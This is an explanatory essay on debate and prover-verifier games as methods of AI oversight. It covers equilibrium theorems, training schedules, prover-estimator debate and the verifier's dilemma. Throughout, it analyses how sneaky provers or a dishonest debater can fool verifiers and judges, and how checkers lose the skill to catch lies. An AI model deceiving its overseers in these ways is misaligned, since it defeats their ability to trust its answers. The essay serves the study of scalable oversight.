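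One model plays both provers, and its prompt assigns the role. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that convince it. A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score. The verifier's loss is an average over solutions from both provers, and it is zero only if the verifier gives 1 to every correct solution it receives and 0 to every incorrect one.

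Their Theorem 1 states that the strategies form an equilibrium with the verifier leading if and only if two conditions hold. The helpful prover solves every problem correctly and gets a score of 1 (completeness), and every incorrect solution that any prover could write gets a score of 0 (soundness).

The argument resembles the one for Theorem 2 of Anil and colleagues. If some incorrect solution got a score above 0, the sneaky prover would do best to use it or a more convincing one, and the verifier's loss would be above 0. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by giving a correct solution. The theorem allows the verifier to reject correct solutions written in a style it can't follow, as long as it accepts the ones the helpful prover writes. This rewards the helpful prover for writing solutions that are easy to check.

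Kirchner and colleagues assume that the provers can choose any solution to any problem, but acknowledge that real language models cover only some of these possibilities and choose their words at random. They also assume in their proof that the verifier can reduce its loss to zero. A small verifier may have no strategy that does this. In that case its best strategy as leader, if it has one, will make mistakes, and the theorem no longer applies.

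The theorem requires the helpful prover to be both right and easy to check. In training, these goals conflicted, and the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the answer right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) proposes dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer, even if it is wrong. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

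Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and its output is checkable. Checkable means the verifier accepts the translation whenever the solver is right and rejects every argument for a wrong answer. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator presents the wrong answer as convincingly as it can, and the verifier rejects it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee anything about how often the solver is right.

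The proof assumes that the verifier's options include a perfect classifier, one that accepts every solution with a correct final answer and rejects all others. This is a strange assumption about a weak verifier, because such a classifier could solve the problem without an argument from the prover, by trying possible answers until it accepted one. But the proof could use a weaker assumption, that some verifier rejects every argument for a wrong answer and accepts at least one argument for each right answer. A weak verifier might meet this condition if arguments are easier to check than to find.

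### What leading means in training

When two networks train together, the training procedure determines which one leads, since neither actually commits to a strategy. The verifier leads if training updates it based on how well it would do once the prover had fully adapted to the update. The prover follows if it trains against a verifier that stays fixed, or almost fixed, for long enough.

In the game with the blue and red pluses, suppose the prover sends blank messages and the verifier always answers 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. Now change the verifier so that it answers 60% if it finds a blue plus at the coordinates in the message, and 40% otherwise. Against blank messages, it always answers 40%, and its loss rises to 1.03 bits, so training that compares the two verifiers against the current prover rejects the change. But if the prover has time to adapt, it starts sending the coordinates of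 blue pluses, and the verifier's loss falls to 0.74 bits. To detect this improvement, training has to let the prover adapt before comparing the verifiers.

In terms of gradients, let w_v be the verifier's parameters, w_p the prover's, L_v the verifier's loss, and w_p\*(w_v) the prover's best reply. The effect of a small change in the verifier is

dL_v/dw_v = ∂L_v/∂w_v + (∂L_v/∂w_p) · (dw_p\*/dw_v).

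The first term is the direct effect on the verifier's loss, with the prover held fixed. The second is the effect through the prover's response. Ordinary training follows only the first term, so it aims at a Nash equilibrium.

Hammond and Adam-Day describe ways to include the second term. Calculating it exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the prover, which isn't feasible for a large network. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) replaces the inverse with a step size, but it may fail to converge. Hammond and Adam-Day also cite a result that if training uses the exact term and the verifier learns much more slowly than the prover, training will, with high probability, settle near a local Stackelberg equilibrium, which is one that small changes can't improve on. They didn't use these methods in their own experiments.

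A simpler approximation is to update the prover many times for each verifier update. This keeps the prover close to its best reply, so the verifier learns from the strongest attacks on its current strategy. But it doesn't reproduce the second term, and it won't necessarily get a verifier to start using messages it ignores.

Anil and colleagues aimed for Nash equilibria because computing the prover's response takes so much computation, and planned to check afterwards whether the verifier was also playing a leader's strategy. In one task they updated the verifier five times for each update of the prover, which is the opposite of what a leading verifier calls for. They found that extra verifier updates help stop it from ignoring the prover early in training. In the task with the coloured pluses, they started with one update each and gave the prover up to 15 once the verifier was doing well.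 This order makes sense, because the verifier first has to learn that messages can be useful and then has to withstand a prover that exploits it.

Kirchner and colleagues start each round by training a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. They then freeze the verifier and train a new prover against it. The prover is a follower, because it has thousands of updates to adapt to a fixed verifier. But the verifier isn't quite a leader, because it learns from attacks on earlier verifiers rather than from the attacks the next prover will develop against it. It approximates a leader only if the attacks from earlier rounds come to cover most of what the next prover could try.

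Kim and Lee use a similar schedule but give each round's training data twice the weight of the previous round's. The latest translators therefore supply just over half of the data, so the verifier responds more quickly to new attacks but gets less practice on old ones.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

A verifier's accuracy during training doesn't show that it can lead, because it may have learned to recognise a habit of the current prover instead of checking the proof. For example, if the prover sent longer messages about blue pluses, the verifier could do well by looking only at message length. Its accuracy would collapse once the prover stopped doing this.

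Anil and colleagues therefore freeze the verifier after training and attack it in two ways. They keep training the prover against it, and they optimise individual messages directly, without using a network to produce them. Direct optimisation corresponds to the order of play in which the prover learns the question before choosing its strategy. A verifier at a leader's equilibrium already takes the prover's best reply into account, so neither attack should fool it. If an attack succeeds, the verifier isn't sound and training hasn't reached that equilibrium.

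It is better to test a verifier with a newly trained prover than with the one from the original training, which may be weak for reasons unrelated to the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their sneaky prover took longer to fool the verifier in later rounds, but sharing weights with the helpful prover might have slowed it down. To rule this out, they trained separate sneaky provers against the frozen verifiers, using three reward functions, and counted the training steps each needed to find a convincing wrong solution.

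The test can reveal that a verifier is unsound, but passing it doesn't prove soundness, because the attacker may have missed a false proof that the verifier would accept. A pass is also weak evidence about provers stronger than those tested. A verifier that rejects everything would pass too, so the developer also has to check that a helpful prover can get true claims accepted.

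## Prover-estimator debate and its leader-follower guarantee

In prover-estimator debate, Alice commits first and Bob adapts to her, whereas the strongest results in the prover-verifier games came from having the checker commit first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, so Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of an argument is to be true and never has to find the error.

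The paper first appeared in June 2025. A July 2026 version corrects the main theorem, and the account below follows the corrected version except where it compares the two.

### One round of the protocol

Before the first round, Alice answers a yes-or-no question and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random number generator then draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. If Bob gives her answer a 70% chance of being right, she has a 70% chance of earning the reward.

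Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make these depend on each other, for example by saying that exactly one subclaim is false but that it could be any of them.
4. The random number generator draws true or false for every subclaim, using Bob's probabilities. The agreed rule combines the draws into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
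5. Alice's reward depends on the gap between this verdict and Bob's earlier probability. She gains the gap if she named its direction correctly, loses it if she named the wrong direction, and gets nothing if she said "about right".
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

After *d* rounds of splitting, the judge settles the last claim, and that answer replaces the verdict in step 5. The judge looks at evidence from Alice, who produces it without seeing the rest of the debate and so can't adapt it to the challenge. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

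In symbols, let *s* be 1 if Alice says "too low", −1 if she says "too high" and 0 if she says "about right". Let *v* be the verdict, *p* Bob's earlier probability and *k* the number of rounds left, counting the current one. Her reward for the round is

s(v − p)/ρ^*k*.

The stakes therefore grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, the opening reward is 1/64, and the stakes are 1/16 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1 when the judge decides.

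Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his estimates for its subclaims imply 80%. If Alice said the 30% was too low, she gains 0.5 times the stake on average. Bob can avoid this loss by making his subclaim estimates agree with the 30%, but then at least one of them has to be wrong too, and Alice can continue the debate on that subclaim.

### Why an honest Alice comes out ahead

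In the earlier example, Alice truthfully says that 400 of 600 papers support a statistical assumption, so ρ = 4. Suppose the evidence for each claim about a single paper is equally sturdy. If Bob is honest, he agrees with Alice's answer, she earns the opening 1/64, and neither side gains anything after that.

Now suppose Bob says there is no chance that the assumption is justified. Alice then loses the opening 1/64. To stay consistent, Bob has to make at least 100 of the 400 papers unsound in every draw. He can spread the lie evenly by giving each paper a 75% chance of being sound, so that his error on any one paper is only 1/4. He can spread the error again in the next round, reducing it to 1/16. The table shows what Alice earns, depending on when Bob stops lying.

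| Bob starts telling the truth | His remaining error | Stake | Alice gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the 600 papers | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| About the evidence for one paper | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Never, so the judge corrects him | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Bob saves 1/64 and loses 1/16 in every case. Each round lets him divide his error by at most ρ, but it also multiplies the stake by ρ.

The general proof adds up the same amounts. Let *e*_k be Bob's error on the current claim when there are *k* rounds left. If his largest error on a subclaim is *e*_(k−1), the verdict can be off by at most ρ*e*_(k−1), so Alice gains at least (*e*_k − ρ*e*_(k−1))/ρ^*k* on average. When these gains are added up, the errors from the middle rounds cancel. What remains is a total of at least

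1/ρ^(*d*+1) + *e*_d (1/ρ^*d* − 1/ρ^(*d*+1)).

This is smallest when Bob's opening error, *e*_d, is zero. Bob therefore does best against an honest Alice by being honest himself, and she always gets at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

### An error that neither side can find

Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one enormous function. The function probably contains bugs, but even its author may not know where. Suppose that it has 100 blocks, exactly one is faulty, and Alice and Bob can only guess which. Alice nevertheless claims that the function works. To support this, she makes 100 subclaims, one for each block, that the block is correct.

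In a debate where Bob has to pick the faulty block, he succeeds one time in a hundred. In prover-estimator debate, he instead gives the function no chance of working and each block a 99% chance of being correct. These estimates are consistent because he says that exactly one block is faulty and each is equally likely to be the one, and Alice gains nothing in the first round.

She now has to pick a block and say in which direction Bob is wrong. If she says that 99% is too low and the judge then rules on the block, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Her average is

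0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying "too high" also averages zero. Alice could profit only by knowing something about the location of the bug that Bob's estimates leave out.

The calculation also shows that the outcome of a single debate is weak evidence about the question debated. Alice lies in all 100 cases and comes out slightly ahead in 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only that honesty has a higher average payoff than lying, not that the judge can tell who is right on every question. They believe that some averaging of this kind is necessary, but leave open how to prove it.

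Bob can use the same tactic to cheat an honest Alice whose argument is fragile. Suppose all 100 blocks are correct and Alice says so. Bob again says that exactly one is faulty. With ρ = 4 and one round of splitting, Alice should earn at least 1/16, or about 0.06, but she gets only 0.01 when the judge rules on a block. Her argument has a fragility of 100, so the stakes don't grow fast enough to protect it.

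This is why Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples of obfuscation. She had always considered obfuscation a completeness problem, because the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones.

### What the 2026 correction changed

The July 2026 version changes the definition of a stable argument. Suppose that a conclusion holds if at least two of three subclaims are true, and that all three are in fact true. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If he treats them as independent, his estimates imply a 2.8% chance that the conclusion is false. If he instead gives a 10% chance that all three are false together, each subclaim still has a 90% chance of being true, but the conclusion has a 10% chance of being false.

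The first version of the paper measured the error in Bob's probability for each subclaim, given how the earlier ones had turned out. It called an argument stable if the conclusion changed little whenever each of these conditional probabilities was off by less than ε. This definition doesn't cover the Bob who says that the three subclaims are either all true or all false. Once the first comes out false, he gives the second no chance of being true, so his conditional probability is as wrong as it can be, even though his overall estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points.

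The corrected definition uses the overall probabilities and allows the errors to coincide in any pattern. The first version's theorem required errors to shrink by at least half from the subclaims to the conclusion. That is impossible if errors can coincide, because Bob can always make the conclusion as uncertain as the subclaims. The corrected theorem instead lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ and makes the stakes grow by the same factor. In the first version, the stakes grew by a factor of 8/ε each round, which is 400 when ε = 0.02.

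The new definition also affects one of the first version's remedies for fragile arguments, in which Alice supports each part of an argument with many independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. Suppose an argument needs all *q* of its parts and each part has 99 pieces of evidence, so 50 must be wrong to overturn a part. If those 50 can all be wrong together, each part's fragility is 99/50 and the total is nearly 2*q*, compared with *q* without the vote. Voting helps only if something prevents the errors from coinciding, and the protocol can't check whether evidence is independent, a limitation already stated in the first version.

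### Theorem 6.1

The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 assumes that some Alice can correctly answer the questions and all the subclaims that come up, and that her arguments are ρ-stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction γ of questions. Under these assumptions, there is a single honest Alice who earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against every Bob, of any size, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions.

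The soundness half states that for every Alice, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. Alice's arguments don't have to be stable for this half, and she doesn't have to know whether her subclaims are true. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. One who is right 90% of the time can be held to about 0.0141 plus η.

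Alice therefore has a guarantee, but Bob has only a reply to each strategy Alice might use. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, call this "technically much weaker" than each player having a dominant strategy.

### Building Bob from Alice

The proof of the soundness half constructs Bob from a given Alice, aiming to give him probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. A test is any short calculation that takes the claim, the subclaims, Bob's probabilities and a list of answers to the subclaims, may consult Alice a few times, and produces a number between −1 and 1. Bob succeeds if, for every test, the average result for the true answers is within δ of the average for answers drawn from his probabilities.

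The construction uses online gradient descent, a method of making repeated small corrections to a guess:

1. Start with a Bob who gives all 2^*q* combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test whose average differs by at least δ between the true answers and Bob's.
3. Shift Bob's probabilities a little in the direction that reduces this difference.
4. Repeat until no test can tell them apart.

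A standard theorem about this method shows that the search must end within a number of steps proportional to 2^*q*/δ². Each step adds a few calculations to Bob, including calls to Alice, so limiting the number of steps also limits his size.

Alice's reward in a round is one such test, so her average reward changes by less than δ if true answers replace the ones drawn from Bob's probabilities. With true answers, the verdict on the current claim is correct, and she gains only if she can predict whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low. That estimate also passed the tests, so predicting its error gains her at most another δ on average. Her challenges therefore gain her at most 2δ a round. Her only other reward is the opening one, which on average is about what it would be if the true answer had replaced the drawn one.

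Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. In the corrected proof, his size is on the order of *q*·2^(3*q*)·*n*·*d*²/η², where *q* is the number of subclaims, *n* is the length of the question in bits, and *d* is the number of rounds. The bound doesn't depend on Alice's size, because a call to her counts as a single step, but it grows exponentially with *q*. If 4 of 6 papers support a conclusion that needs more than half, then ρ = 4. With *q* = 6, two rounds and η = 1/3200, a value the next theorem calls for, the formula gives about 64 trillion steps for every bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. With 600 papers, the factor 2^(3*q*) alone has more than 500 digits. A much smaller Bob may exist, but the theorem doesn't show this.

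Nobody can carry out the construction either, because searching for a test in step 2 requires the true answers, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find him without those answers. In the discussion of the blog post, Jacob Pfau suggested that this existence result may be too weak to matter in practice.

### Why Bob has to follow

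Bob's estimates are good because a particular Alice cannot exploit them. In the example with the faulty block, he gives every block a 99% chance of being correct, and an Alice who can only guess gains nothing. Another Alice may have learned that such bugs are usually in the error-handling code. If she can find the faulty block every time, she says that 99% is too high for that block and gains 0.99, which is almost the most Bob can lose.

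The proof has to fix Alice before it constructs Bob, because Alice writes the subclaims in later rounds. Bob's estimates are accurate on average over the subclaims that one Alice tends to write, and another Alice may write very different ones. Bob could prepare for all possible Alices at once only for the opening estimate, where every Alice faces the same questions and the construction can include tests that consult any of them.

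Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the setting assumes two similar models, and that Bob should also be able to see Alice's context or internal computations. Irving expects that if Alice were a much stronger model, she would find arguments Bob couldn't handle.

Because Bob has to respond to the current Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice. Guan and Hou followed this advice when they tried to train the protocol, but Bob's estimates didn't become reliable.

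### Theorem 6.2

Theorem 6.2 turns these results into a statement about equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which Bob is within α of his best reply to Alice and Alice is within α of the best payoff she could get as the leader. If α is less than ε/ρ^(*d*+1) and nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice could give, then in every such equilibrium she answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly.

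Let γ now be the share of questions that Alice gets wrong. The proof compares her with an honest Alice:

- The honest Alice would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(*d*+1), even against Bob's best reply. The 2ε allows for questions on which she lacks the answers or a stable argument.
- The actual Alice earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η + α, because some Bob could hold her to this amount without the α, and the actual Bob is within α of his best reply.
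- The honest Alice's payoff can exceed the actual one by at most α, or the actual Alice would not be close enough to her best.

Together, these give γ ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)ρ^(*d*+1). With η = ε/ρ^(*d*+1) and α < η, the right-hand side is less than 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε.

With ρ = 4, two rounds and ε = 0.02, the theorem limits Alice's errors to 10%. This requires α to be less than 0.02/64, or about 0.0003. Alice's payoff in a single debate can range from about −1.3 to +1.3, so each player can fall short of optimal by at most about 1/8,500 of that range. With five rounds, the limit on α falls to about 0.000005.

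The allowance of 2ε is also easy to use up. It is large enough if the honest Alice recognises the questions she can't handle and doesn't dispute Bob's estimates on them, since she then loses nothing. If she argues anyway and loses as much as possible, about one such question in 2,000 uses up the allowance.

### From a reply to a trained Bob

Theorem 6.2 applies to the outcome of training only if training ends very close to an equilibrium in which Bob replies to Alice. Even then, the result holds only on average over the training questions.

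The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the developer can train Bob once and reuse him. If the developer freezes Bob and keeps training Alice, or uses Bob to check a different model, his estimates may no longer suit his opponent.

If Bob had a good reply to every *mixture* of Alices, the minimax theorem would give one mixture of Bobs that does well against every Alice. Theorem 6.1 gives him a good reply only to each single Alice, which isn't enough. In the game with two functions, for example, Bob has a perfect reply to each placement of the bug but not to a coin toss between them.

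It may be possible to extend the proof to mixtures of Alices. Bob would have to be larger, because he would need to work out from Alice's messages which members of the mixture he could be facing and consult all of them. The extended proof would still give only a mixture of Bobs, and the developer would have to train enough Bobs to play that mixture.

### Reading success from Alice's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. If Alice can't find arguments that are both stable and within her knowledge, her average payoff falls below a known threshold. If her average payoff is high enough, most of her answers are right.

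This does follow if Bob is close to his best reply. If Alice's average payoff is *V*, the soundness half of Theorem 6.1 implies that she is right on at least a share

ρ^(*d*+1)(*V* − η − α)

of the questions. With the numbers used above, an average payoff of 1/64 means that at least 96% of her answers are correct.

But we can't tell from the payoff whether Bob is close to his best reply. Suppose Alice is wrong on half the questions and Bob shares all her mistakes. He is certain of whatever she says, so every draw matches her answer and she collects the opening 1/64. In each later round, she says his estimate is about right, and neither player gains anything. Her average payoff is exactly 1/64, the same as if both players were honest and every answer were correct. By the theorem, there is a better Bob who would hold her to about half that, but training hasn't produced him.

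A payoff well above 1/64 is also a warning, because Alice never gets much more than that against a Bob who plays well. An honest Alice gets 1/16 against a Bob who lies about everything, and a dishonest Alice may get as much against a Bob who makes poor estimates. The developer can look for a better Bob by freezing Alice and training new opponents against her, although this test has the same limits as an attack on a frozen verifier.

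*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same dependence explicit. It lists exploration guarantees (assurance that training tries the strategies that matter) as a requirement separate from the debate protocol. It also requires good human input, because every reward in the protocol ultimately depends on the judge, and a consistent bias in the judge's answers would change what a high payoff means.

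In the comments on the blog post, Charlie Steiner gave the example of people tending to disbelieve claims with a negative tone. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose their tone. If Bob predicts the judge's answers, his estimates may contradict each other, and if he keeps them consistent, he will disagree with the judge. Alice can gain reward in either case. Irving agreed that this is a big issue and pointed out that biased judgements could make the answer wrong even if people checked every branch of the argument, which debate is only a faster way of doing.

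The developer also has to detect a small difference in payoff. An Alice who is always right earns 0.0156, and one who is right 90% of the time can earn about 0.0141. If her payoff has a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, the developer needs about 37,000 debates, each with a ruling from the judge, for that difference to be three times the standard error.

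## Challenges that honest play leaves unused

In a recursive debate, Alice tells the truth because Bob would expose a lie. If she never lies, Bob never has to expose one, so her honesty depends on replies that the players hardly ever use. A Nash equilibrium requires good play only in situations that arise, so Bob can be in equilibrium even if he can no longer make those replies.

### Replies that nobody needs

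Suppose Alice truthfully says in the prime-counting game that there are 6 primes up to 16. Bob's strategy also covers what he would do if she said 7 and split it into 4 and 3. He should challenge the 3, which is false. But if his strategy is to challenge the 4, which is true, their strategies still form a Nash equilibrium. Alice already wins every debate, so she can't gain by lying, and Bob loses to a truthful Alice whatever he does.

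Game theorists call a situation *off-path* if it never occurs when all players follow their equilibrium strategies. If Alice's equilibrium strategy is to always tell the truth, every position that contains a false claim is off-path.

The judge can have the same problem. In their debates about physics questions, Barnes and Christiano's team told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. A judge who does this may give strange verdicts when both debaters lie. The team reasoned that this doesn't change optimal play, but acknowledged that they hadn't worked out how it would affect training, where both models may often lie.

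*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that players in the honest equilibrium of Demski's game concede as soon as the rules allow, so training gives them little practice at the later moves that defeat dishonest objections. Suppose Alice lies in 1% of the cases where she could, and a debate continues only while Bob has a lie to answer. In a million debates, Bob sees about 10,000 false opening answers, 100 false defences of those answers, and one false defence after that.

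Demski didn't expect short debates to slow training much, because Bob has a reason to speak up whenever Alice plays badly. This reasoning holds only if Bob can still recognise bad play.

### Stricter kinds of equilibrium

Game theorists have several stricter definitions of equilibrium that also cover off-path play. One is *subgame perfection*, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where every player knows exactly what has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach.

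Suppose Bob can see when Alice lies and can appeal to a panel of experts. If she is honest, both get 0. If she lies and he doesn't appeal, she gets 1 and he gets −1. If she lies and he appeals, she gets −1 and he gets −2, because he wins 1 but using the panel subtracts 3.

If Bob's strategy is to appeal against every lie, Alice does best to be honest, and he never has to pay for the panel. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect. Once Alice has lied, Bob loses less by not appealing, so his threat to appeal isn't *credible*. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, Alice lies and Bob does nothing. If the panel were free, Bob would gain by appealing, so his threat would be credible and Alice would be honest.

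Subgame perfection also rules out the strategy in which Bob would challenge the wrong half in the prime-counting game. Players with unlimited computing power can find the best reply in every position by working backwards from the last move.

If a player doesn't know what has happened so far, no subgame starts at that point, so subgame perfection doesn't restrict what the player does there. David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *sequential equilibrium* covers this case by requiring each player to have a belief about what may have happened and to choose the best action given that belief, even in situations that never arise. The beliefs must also be ones the players could reach if everyone made very rare mistakes.

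For example, suppose Alice normally attaches her working. If she leaves it out, Bob can't tell whether she is hiding a false answer or didn't bother to justify a true one. If the panel costs 3, appealing leaves him worse off whatever he believes, so no sequential equilibrium includes a threat to appeal whenever the working is missing. If it costs 1, appealing raises his payoff from −1 to 0 when the answer is false and lowers it from 0 to −1 when the answer is true, so he should appeal if he thinks the answer is more likely false than true.

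Selten's *trembling-hand perfection* assumes that players occasionally choose a move they didn't intend. It keeps only the equilibria that the players could approach as these mistakes become rarer. Suppose a program ships only if two reviewers both approve it, and each earns 1 if it ships and nothing otherwise. Both rejecting the program is a Nash equilibrium, because neither reviewer can change the result alone. But if each reviewer might approve it by accident, the other does better by approving it too, so trembling-hand perfection rules out this equilibrium.

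### The fading incentive in the checking game

In the checking game, "honest, never check" is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame perfect, because Bob decides whether to check without knowing whether Alice has lied, so the only subgame is the whole game. It is even a sequential equilibrium, because Bob correctly believes that Alice never lies, and given that belief he does equally well by checking or skipping.

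Trembling-hand perfection does remove it. If Alice lies by accident with probability ε, Bob earns −1 + 2ε by checking and −1 by skipping, so he should check every time, however small ε is. The only remaining equilibrium is "honest, always check".

But this result holds only if checking doesn't lower Bob's payoff. If each check lowers it by 0.001, he should check only when Alice lies more than once in 2,000 answers. As her slips become rarer than that, the only equilibrium that survives is the one in which Alice is honest and Bob never checks. Any other reduction in his payoff from checking has the same effect.

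Even when checks are free, the incentives can be very weak. If Bob checks with probability *c*, Alice earns 1 by being honest and 1 − 2*c* on average by lying, so lying lowers her average payoff by 2*c*. This difference is 2 if he always checks, 0.2 if he checks a tenth of the time, and zero if he never checks. Bob's incentive similarly depends on Alice. If she lies with probability *p*, he gains 2*p* by checking, so he gains less as she becomes more honest.

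Training doesn't reward Bob for keeping a skill he doesn't use. He finds lies with the same parameters he uses for everything else, so an update that improves another skill may make him worse at finding lies. If Alice isn't lying, his reward doesn't fall, so training doesn't correct the change.

Irving and colleagues recognised this danger in 2018. They hoped that training would be stable around the Nash equilibria, but warned that if it isn't, agents that have become honest may forget how to answer lies and could then be defeated if lying reappears by chance. In the checking game, Alice earns no more from an unchecked lie than from honesty, so lies would spread only by chance. If she earned 1.2 from an unchecked lie, as in the earlier version with costly checks, training would favour lying whenever Bob checked less than 1/11 of the time.

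Making Bob check every answer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose he always checks, but finds a lie only with probability *a*, so that lying lowers Alice's expected reward by 2*a*. If she is always honest, there are no lies to find, and Bob earns the same reward whether he checks carefully or just writes "no errors found". So *a* can fall even while his checking rate stays at 100%.

### Checking as a matter of routine

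One remedy is a check that doesn't depend on suspicion. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob samples subclaims at random, so he doesn't have to know which one is false. If Alice's arguments pass the fragility test, every debate runs to the last round and the judge rules on a subclaim, even if she has never lied.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Alice loses at least one run in 64 if she gives a wrong answer. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, lying lowers her expected payoff by at least 2/64, or about 0.03, per run. This incentive is weak, but it does not weaken further as honest answers accumulate.

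The protocol keeps this property only if Bob's sampling is a fixed rule. If Bob is a trained model and Alice is honest, he gets the same reward whichever subclaims he picks, so he could drift towards picking only one kind. Alice could then lie about the others.

A human judge who has ruled on thousands of true subclaims may also stop looking closely, and as long as Alice is honest, approving everything leads to no mistakes. Routine sampling removes the need for Bob to stay skilled at finding errors, but the judge must still be able to recognise them.

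### Lies on purpose

A developer can also make sure there are always lies to find. In Kirchner and colleagues' work, sneaky provers write convincing wrong solutions in every round of training, however reliable the helpful prover has become.

Requiring one player in a zero-sum debate to defend a false answer similarly gives the honest player practice at the later replies, because the opponent has a reason to contest every point to the end. Assigned sides have this advantage over a game in which both debaters may give the same answer and stop.

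Both methods assume that deliberate lies resemble the lies an ordinary Alice might start to tell. For example, if sneaky provers mostly hide arithmetic errors, the verifier gets little practice at finding a false assumption in the first line of a solution.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano's team used *cross-examination* to deal with ambiguity. Suppose Alice claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says 3 of them lie between 0 and 5, and 2 lie between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each count is correct under some reading of "between", but she has counted 5 twice.

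Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since. He asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, her second claim is false. If it says yes, her two ranges overlap and she can't add the counts. If different copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge sees an answer only if a debater quotes it. Alice must choose a meaning at the start because Bob might ask about it later. In complexity theory, this questioning raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose answers a computer can verify in exponential time using an exponentially long proof. Alice can't show such a proof to the judge, but the copies must answer questions about it consistently.

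Cross-examination can make it easier to challenge Alice, but the challenge still goes unused when she is honest, because her answers are consistent and Bob gains nothing by asking. To expose a contradiction, Bob may only need to ask two copies of Alice the same question and compare their answers. A developer could have software do this in every debate, but Bob would still need skill to find a question that matters.

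The method assumes that the copies can't communicate and that Bob can predict how Alice will answer. It may also wrongly flag honest players, because two honest copies may disagree if Bob asks something obscure enough, such as a complicated version of "Does a falling tree make a sound when nobody hears it?"

A dishonest Alice wants her copies to agree with each other while remaining unpredictable to Bob's copies. The team compared this to two teams of two playing Rock-Paper-Scissors, and thought the resulting game had no equilibrium. If so, the difficulty is more basic, and none of the stricter kinds of equilibrium would help.

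### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain designers have faced the same problem with real money. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, computers called miners used to compete to add the next group of transactions, or block, and were supposed to check the blocks others added. But miners received no reward for checking, as Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier’s Dilemma*.

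In the *verifier's dilemma*, a miner who checks a block thoroughly can fall behind in the race to add the next one, but skipping the check risks building on a block that other miners will reject. Truebit, a company founded by Jason Teutsch, traces the dilemma to a 2015 paper he wrote with Loi Luu, Raghav Kulkarni and Prateek Saxena. In July 2015, the dilemma contributed to a split in the Bitcoin blockchain that temporarily disrupted the network.

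*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed rewarding miners for finding errors and penalising them for false alarms. Without the penalty, a miner could challenge every answer and lose nothing by being wrong.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, argued that such rewards aren't enough. They designed TrueBit, a system in which a *solver* performs a computation for a customer and *verifiers* check the result. If a verifier disputes the result, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, which Ethereum's miners check, much as the judge does in doubly-efficient debate.

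Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit to pay verifiers for finding errors and to make sure that there are errors to find. On average, it forces the solver to submit a wrong result for one task in a thousand, and a verifier who reports it wins a jackpot. Without these forced errors, verifiers would have no reason to look unless they expected to find mistakes. If TrueBit instead paid them for each check, they could collect the money without looking carefully.

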